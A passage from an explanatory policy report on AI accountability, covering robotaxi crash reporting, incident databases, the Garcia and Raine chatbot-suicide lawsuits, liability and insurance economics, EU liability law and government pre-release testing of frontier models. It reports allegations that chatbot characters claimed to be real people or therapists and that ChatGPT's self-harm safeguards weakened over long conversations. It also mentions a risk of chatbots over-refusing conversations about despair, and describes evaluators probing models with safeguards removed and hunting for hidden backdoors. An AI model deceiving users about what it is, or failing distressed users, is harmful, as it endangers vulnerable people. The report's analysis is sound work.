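A robotaxi that causes a crash by swerving or braking counts as involved even if it touches nothing. The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and waiting to verify the facts does not extend it. For automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

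Until 2025 companies had one day to report a serious crash. The deadline is now longer, which probably does little harm because NHTSA mostly uses the reports to find patterns. Cruise filed a false report within the one-day deadline.

The reports have prompted investigations. NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after two crash reports under the order and two public accounts of near misses. Another investigation, into hard braking, also began with events Cruise had reported under the order, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles that August because it could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation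 PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Sixteen similar reports could show a fault in the software that a single report of a driver being cut off could hardly have shown.

The order's main gap is that it covers only crashes. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described federal work on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget lists a related plan to develop repeatable tests of driving skills and measures to predict and track safety.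 The plan would move the United States some way towards testing before release, but it is only at the stage of seeking public comment.

### Why test driving cannot rule out rare harms

Suppose that each mile carries the same small chance *p* of a fatal failure, independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

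(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This rule also lies behind the estimates for Utah's prescriptions and Rite Aid's cameras. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied it to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that a driverless car was no worse, a company would need

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

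without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. To show that the cars were clearly better than people would take billions of miles.

Cruise's fault was rare in this way. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of test driving would have had a 10% chance of revealing the fault at the higher rate and a 1% chance at the lower rate. For a 95% chance, Cruise would have needed between 30 million and 300 million miles of test driving.

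But the arithmetic applies only when testers wait for a dangerous situation to turn up in ordinary driving, and they can also create one. An engineer who had anticipated the Cruise crash could have put a dummy under a car on a closed track and found the fault in an afternoon. Cruise simulated comparable collisions after the crash. Reporting lets regulators take situations that nobody had imagined and add them to the tests every company must pass, which is a strong reason to have both testing and reporting.

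### Waymo's record so far

Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and was adding more than two million a week, so it has probably passed 275 million since. That distance is enough only if there were no deaths, and Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. If that death counts, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Analysts could leave out deaths that the robotaxi did not cause, but then they would have to remove the same kind of death from the human figure. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the miles do not all test the same version.

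Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare their rates sooner. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same four urban areas. They took the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data, limited it to comparable roads, and adjusted it for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The last figure is based on a handful of Waymo crashes, so its margin of error is wide.

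All the authors worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo has to report its crashes under the federal order and publishes its mileage. The choice of benchmark depends more on judgement, but only a very large error would turn reductions of this size into an increase. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. The evidence on deaths is still limited. None of this evidence can be applied to another company's cars.

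A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 violations. No car had hit a child, so Waymo had no crash to report under the federal order, and the regulator needed the school district's evidence.

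### Why counts need a denominator

Avride responded to the investigation by saying that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That may be true, but no one can judge whether 16 crashes is a lot without knowing how far the cars drove. If one operator has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in one million, the second has fewer crashes but five times the crash rate.

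The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. NHTSA obtained detailed mileage from Cruise only as part of a settlement, but it could require the same figures from every company. Without those figures, a growing company will look more dangerous every year even if its cars get safer.

The number of reported crashes can be misleading too. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and so will have more to report. NHTSA also warns that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled driver-assistance crashes as automated-driving crashes, and vice versa.

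### Databases of AI incidents

Most AI systems have no equivalent of the crash-reporting order. In the United States, an employer whose hiring tool discriminates generally does not have to report it to any authority, and Colorado repealed the law that would have required such reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents. The European duty on high-risk systems has yet to take effect in practice, and the two state laws cover only catastrophic risks from a few frontier developers.

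Researchers therefore rely on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both collect news reports of harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that these sources are biased towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or widespread harm. A fatal robotaxi crash will get into the database within days, but Robodebt's hundreds of thousands of false debts were much harder to see as one event.

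Entries in an incident database also differ in how many cases they cover. When the researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one case each, while the 2025 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, nearly all from a few entries that each described many users. The increase is sixfold if counted by entries and at least 5,000-fold if counted by cases, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

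### Do real incidents trigger legal duties?

Two studies from 2026 used such records to examine what happens after an AI system causes harm. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database. They kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of systems in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse and similar cases, which left 480. They used software to search these reports for signs that organisations had taken the steps called for by the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

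In 77% of incidents, researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale. Among incidents serious enough that the Act requires a report to an authority, 83% had no sign of one. The researchers found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in 0.4%.

The figures from Mumtaz and colleagues are evidence of how little the public can learn about a company's safeguards after something goes wrong. They do not show that 77% of these organisations broke the law. The AI Act's monitoring duty does not apply yet, many of the incidents happened before the Act existed or outside Europe, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Journalists also rarely mention impact assessments, even when a company has done one, and Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing evidence does not prove a violation.

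The researchers found that organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Monitoring at least partly met the AI Act's standard in 87.5% of those incidents, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. They caution that well-run organisations may be better at both detecting incidents and meeting the standard, and that problems a company finds and fixes quietly never reach the database. The comparison is also partly circular, because their test for monitoring took into account how the organisation had detected the incident. The 5% share of incidents that organisations found themselves is more informative, though it is too low because the database omits quiet fixes.

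In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined whether anyone stopped the AI systems involved in harmful incidents. Two language models from different companies independently classified about 1,400 incidents under rules Perez set in advance. They found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. For economic and social harms, the usual obstacle was that nobody had the legal authority to stop the system. For physical harms and AI agents, the obstacle was more often that nobody had the technical means. Cruise was an exception on both counts, because the DMV could suspend its permit and the company could take its cars off the road.

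The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. Mumtaz and colleagues found a recall, suspension or withdrawal in 57.5% of their incidents, almost three times the share that Perez found had been stopped. The studies use different samples and definitions, and a keyword search may count an article that only mentions a shutdown. Until people check a good sample of these classifications by hand, legislators should treat both percentages as rough.

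### Getting more out of reports

Critics of incident reporting can fairly say that companies will hide the worst cases and that the public will misread the rest. The Cruise case supports the first complaint and suggests some remedies. Regulators can ask for the video and data as well as a written account, but somebody has to compare them. NHTSA already had the full video when it received Cruise's false report. Agencies can also share one file so that a company cannot give each a different version. Cruise's fines punished the omission, not the crash, which is sensible because it gives companies a financial reason to report honestly.

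Companies will still hesitate to report a near miss if a victim's lawyer can use the report later. In aviation, pilots have been able since 1976 to send confidential reports of unsafe events to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. In return, they usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could collect reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances or passing stopped school buses, and people injured in a crash could still sue.

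Incident counts can mislead, so Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately and comparing how each changes. If harmful cases rise by 50% while use triples, harm per use has halved. The comparison works even if the press covers only a tenth of all cases, as long as that share is about the same in both years. But if a famous lawsuit doubles the share of cases covered, the count doubles with no change in the harm. The researchers therefore attach a confidence level to each estimate and don't classify a trend when the data are too poor. Their method needs figures on use that companies mostly keep private, so requiring companies to publish them would help as much as requiring them to report harm.

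Common errors can be measured without relying on reports. Few of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud appealed, so a count of successful appeals would have made the system look accurate. An agency could instead recheck 500 decisions chosen at random. If 10% were wrong, the true error rate would very likely lie between about 7% and 13%.

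## Chatbots and self-harm lawsuits, and the case for liability

American law rarely requires companies to report harm done by chatbots, so much of what the public knows about it comes from lawsuits. Parents whose teenage sons died by suicide brought the two best-known cases. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended in a settlement, and *Raine v. OpenAI* is still in progress. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death.

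### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones* and died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, as well as its two founders and Google, where the founders had first developed the technology.

Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to keep children talking and had released it without age checks or a proper way to report problems. Some characters allegedly insisted that they were real people or presented themselves as therapists. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described a "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Experts cited by Fortune (2026) argue that chatbots' humanlike manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage emotional bonds. Their argument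 makes her account more plausible, but it is not evidence of what happened in this case.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. The law professor Eric Goldman goes through the ruling claim by claim in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Conway allowed the claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and dismissed one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. She also kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product.

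The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants settled four other cases at the same time. No jury heard the evidence, and no higher court decided whether Conway was right. Other judges may follow her reasoning but do not have to.

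In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to this decision, though senators and regulators were also pressing the company by then.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI in August. In October they filed a *First Amended Complaint* that changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. This change could increase the damages.

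The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google event by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. It also alleges that the company weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death. OpenAI's monitoring software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation, even though ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

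The most specific allegation about testing is based on a document OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5. According to the family, the document suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question at a time. The model scored 100% in the category for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges. The later test may also have used harder questions, so longer conversations may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

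A perfect score on single questions would be weak evidence of safety even if a model never got worse as a conversation went on. Suppose that a model passes 300 such tests. By the same arithmetic as for Utah's prescriptions, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. For a user who sends 100 messages of that kind, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says Adam had shown significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the chat transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI (2025) said the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public. People outside the case cannot judge which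 side describes the conversations more fairly until they can read them in full.

A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 so that one judge could handle their common issues (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). The court's order lists *Raine* among them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A separate wrongful-death case is going ahead in federal court, where a judge declined to pause it in April (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

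States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed a case in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed one on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October complaints mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints also allege that it rushed successive releases with too little safety testing. Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of AI agents.

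### What the plaintiffs have to prove

A plaintiff who claims negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. The Raines' allegation about a one-week safety review fits a negligence claim well because it concerns how the company behaved.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must instead prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, its design, or the lack of an adequate warning. The chatbot cases concern design and warnings.

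In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A jury would probably compare the chatbot with a safer alternative, such as one that ends a dangerous conversation or alerts a parent. This is similar to the comparison made in a negligence case, so strict liability for design is less strict than it sounds.

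Failure to warn is often the simplest claim. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger, and Conway accepted that as sufficient at that stage. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would ever have seen a warning. That is a fair question, but a company could require a parent's consent and give the warning then.

### Proving the cause

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a transcript shows what a chatbot said without showing what would have happened otherwise. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was

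800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

Among the many people in distress who use chatbots, some would have died anyway, and a chatbot may have helped others survive. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about the individual, such as a change in behaviour after the conversations. The plaintiff must generally show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, but need not prove this with certainty or show that it was the only cause.

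With some exceptions, courts also used to treat suicide as an independent act for which nobody else was liable. Many now ask whether it was foreseeable, so the 377 flagged messages could matter a great deal to the Raines' case if the family can prove them. Foreseeability is harder to argue when a user attacks someone else. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

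People harmed by less visible systems, such as hiring tools, have no transcript to use as evidence. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that proposed AI audits, concluded that a lack of information may keep these people from ever suing. It described audits and disclosure as sources of evidence for their claims.

### Speech or product?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's lawsuit. It cited cases in which families had blamed a suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song or the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. Conway replied that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

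That part of the ruling drew heavy criticism. Goldman calls it clearly wrong because speech means words strung together. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* objects that the judge analyzed the issue only briefly and superficially. The critics are probably right that chatbot output is speech in some sense. But that would not decide the case, because companies can be liable for fraud and defamation, which also consist of words.

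A developer that claims a chatbot's words as its own has a stronger constitutional defence but is also easier to blame for those words. Character Technologies relied instead on its users' right to receive speech, which let it avoid saying who the speaker was.

Strict liability does not normally apply to services or ideas, so it matters whether software counts as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

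Conway took a middle course and treated Character.AI as a product only when claims arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman considers this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The distinction seems workable for features such as age checks or time limits, but it is much harder to apply to a model's tendency to flatter users, which a developer can correct only by changing what the model says. Goldman also argued that the Constitution forbids the government to require age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites.

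According to Focal News, OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service. Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms should be treated the same way. In 2023, a California state judge rejected product liability claims against the platforms, while a federal judge in the same state allowed some such claims after considering each feature separately.

The plaintiffs could still win if they lose this argument, because negligence applies to services too. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The state attorneys general may have an easier case, because they generally do not have to prove what caused a particular death if they can prove that OpenAI misled consumers about safety.

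### Why a company might skip a worthwhile test

The American judge Learned Hand gave the standard formula for negligence in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm it prevents, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is

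0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

which is more than the test costs, so skipping it is negligent. If the company has to pay for any harm in full, it will run the test to save money.

Now suppose that the company could pay only $100 million before it went bankrupt. A larger judgment would cost it no more than that, so the test saves it

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

and it skips the test. Any company worth less than $200 million would do the same. The victims would receive at most a fifth of their losses.

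This result can depend on the legal rule. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so testing protects it from the whole claim rather than a third of it.

| Rule, and what the company can pay | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $500 million | $15 million | $12 million | Test |
| Strict liability, $100 million | $3 million | $4 million | Skip |
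| Negligence, $100 million | $3 million | $2 million | Test |

The last row holds only if victims can prove that the company skipped a test it should have run. If they could prove it half the time, skipping the test would cost the company an expected $1.5 million and would again be cheaper than running it.

The economist Steven Shavell used this kind of reasoning in 1984 to explain why societies need both liability and regulation. Liability is useful because companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and because courts spend money only when someone alleges harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because victims cannot trace the harm to it.

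Shavell also showed how regulation and liability can work together. A regulator that cannot tell how risky each company is must set one standard for all of them, and that standard will be too lenient for the most dangerous companies. The threat of a lawsuit gives those companies a reason to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

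Shavell's argument applies more strongly to some AI developers and harms than to others. OpenAI could pay the damages for a wrongful death many times over, so its main reason to skip a test would be the hope that nobody could prove what caused the death. A start-up with a companion app may have little to lose beyond its investors' money, which partly explains why Garcia fought to keep Google in her case. Even the richest developer would be in the position of the $100 million company if it caused a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers also doubt that anyone could sue before such a disaster happened.

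### What insurance adds

A legislature could require the $100 million company to carry $500 million of insurance. Under strict liability, and ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premium would be $15 million without the test and $10 million with it. The company would run the $2 million test because it lowers the premium by $5 million, and the insurance could pay the victims in full.

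This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company really tested. If the insurer charges every company the same premium, insurance makes the problem worse, because the company no longer pays even the first $100 million itself. Insurers therefore have a reason to inspect their customers' safety work and hire competent auditors, whereas employers in New York have a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

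Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and there are few for AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A legal requirement to carry insurance could therefore effectively ban companies that no insurer would cover. That might be reasonable for a very dangerous system, but not for a harmless one that is merely new.

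### How strict should the rule be?

Supporters of strict liability argue that developers know most about their systems, profit from them and can spread the cost of accidents across millions of customers. The law professor Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability to dangerous frontier AI development. He would add punitive damages when a system does limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk it took, because nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself. The weakness of this proposal is that juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that did not happen.

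Others would hold developers liable only for negligence, which is the approach of the proposed federal duty of care for frontier developers. A careful developer cannot prevent every harm, and it receives only part of the benefit its product brings. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may withhold products that do more good than harm. Negligence also suits cases where several parties are at fault, such as a developer, a deployer and a user who ignored warnings. But a court has to decide what counts as reasonable testing of a language model, and a plaintiff has to find out what the company did.

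Another proposal would protect companies from liability if they meet an official standard. American law already does this for some medical devices. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. They still can if the FDA cleared the device only because it resembled an older product. Protection makes more sense when the check is more demanding, and neither New York's bias audits nor Europe's self-assessments seem demanding enough to justify immunity. NTIA records a warning from The Future Society, a non-profit, that companies might buy audits mainly to avoid liability. Colorado's 2024 Act offered weaker protection, a presumption of reasonable care that the state could rebut.

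Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study tort law (the law of compensation for harm), favour letting courts act before regulators. Sharkey has described a feedback loop in which lawsuits reveal information about a product's risks and regulators use it to write better rules. The chatbot cases offer some support, since the Raine family publicly raised the question of long conversations when no regulator had required companies to test them. The loop fails if companies settle before the evidence comes out, as in *Garcia*. Courts could help by refusing to seal documents that bear on public safety.

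Many in the industry fear that lawsuits will deter useful products. Goldman warns that Conway's reasoning about Google could make any model developer liable for what other companies build with its model, and that developers would then stop sharing their models. Anthropic told NTIA that rules holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms "could hinder progress in AI". Lawsuits have had this effect before, when suits over side effects drove several manufacturers out of the vaccine business in the 1980s. In 1986 Congress replaced most of those suits with a no-fault compensation scheme.

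A family can sue over what a chatbot said, but hardly anyone will sue because it refused to talk. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits may therefore cut off every conversation about despair, including those with people who have nobody else to talk to. The best answer is probably to judge a chatbot's design by its results for all users, which would require companies to share data that only they have.

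### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Injured people, state attorneys general and the Justice Department could sue a developer for unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to make users give up these rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

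The bill would end the argument over whether chatbots are products or services. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, and companies could still raise a free-speech defence, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment.

In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from many lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published technical details of their models. Professionals would remain responsible for using the tools properly, which is defensible if they can check the output. But the nurses who received Epic's sepsis alerts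 could not examine the formula behind them.

### The German ruling on Google's summaries

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users could check for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

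A company whose search engine lists other people's pages has some basis for claiming that it only carries their words. A summary is harder to defend this way because Google's software writes it. Schneier argues that companies should answer for their AI as they do for their employees. He cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but had to honour a discount the chatbot had promised. Since January 2026, California has likewise barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

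Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The true number must be lower, since many searches do not produce a summary. Most errors hurt nobody, but there are so many that even a small share causing harm could lead to many claims. He accepts that the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds, but thinks users would gain if it forced Google to make errors very rare.

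Treating the output as the company's own statement makes clear who its author is, which helps in defamation cases. This approach would help less in a case like *Raine*, where the family would still have to prove what caused the death.

### Europe's two liability proposals

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two laws on compensation. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

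The other proposal became law as the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles in Europe a question American judges disagree on. The only general exception is for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

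Liability under the directive is strict. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can ease the burden in several ways:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
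- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It remains responsible for defects that arise after sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply security updates. It can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence. Courts may spend years deciding what that defence means for AI systems whose developers do not fully understand how they behave.

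The directive could help a European family in the Raines' position, because it covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. The family would not need to prove that the developer was careless, and the court could presume a causal link if the facts made one likely. OpenAI could still point to earlier risk factors.

The directive does much less for people harmed by automated decisions. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool or someone given a false debt like those under Robodebt. The AI Liability Directive might have helped them prove their claims under national law. Even the presumption based on broken safety rules will have limited effect at first, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

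## Government testing of frontier models before release

Liability works worst for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, which is one reason for governments to test the most capable AI models before release. In the United States, developers have let government evaluators test their models since 2024 under voluntary agreements. The evaluators mainly check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon.

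### From the 2023 order to the 2026 agreements

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and the results of their own safety tests to the government, but not to submit models for government testing. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop such tests, and in August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

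President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the testing agreements remained in place. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

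On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, but it did not say how many were done before release.

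The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center also looks for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign systems. The mandate does not mention bias in hiring, wrong medical alerts or conversations with suicidal teenagers.

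### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what stops them now. For example, a criminal gang might be able to write ordinary malware but not know how to attack a water company's control systems. A model that supplied the missing knowledge would make a new kind of attack possible, while one that only wrote the gang's emails faster would change the threat much less.

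Evaluators then turn the missing knowledge into tasks. For cyberattacks, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can score these automatically. Testing a weapon recipe by following it would be unsafe, so in biology and chemistry, evaluators use substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory work or harmless procedures that need similar skills. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it produced through a partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge a model's risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

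The result also depends on how hard the evaluators try to get the model to succeed, which they call elicitation. They have to choose its tools, its instructions, and how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably end in failure. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The second number is closer to the real danger for hacking, because a hacker, unlike someone growing bacteria in a garage, can often make 50 attempts easily and see at once which one worked.

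A model's test score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Evaluators may give human experts the same tasks to see whether the model can do in minutes what takes a specialist a week. For weapons risks, the more important comparison is usually between novices with the model and novices without it, and the difference in their performance is called uplift.

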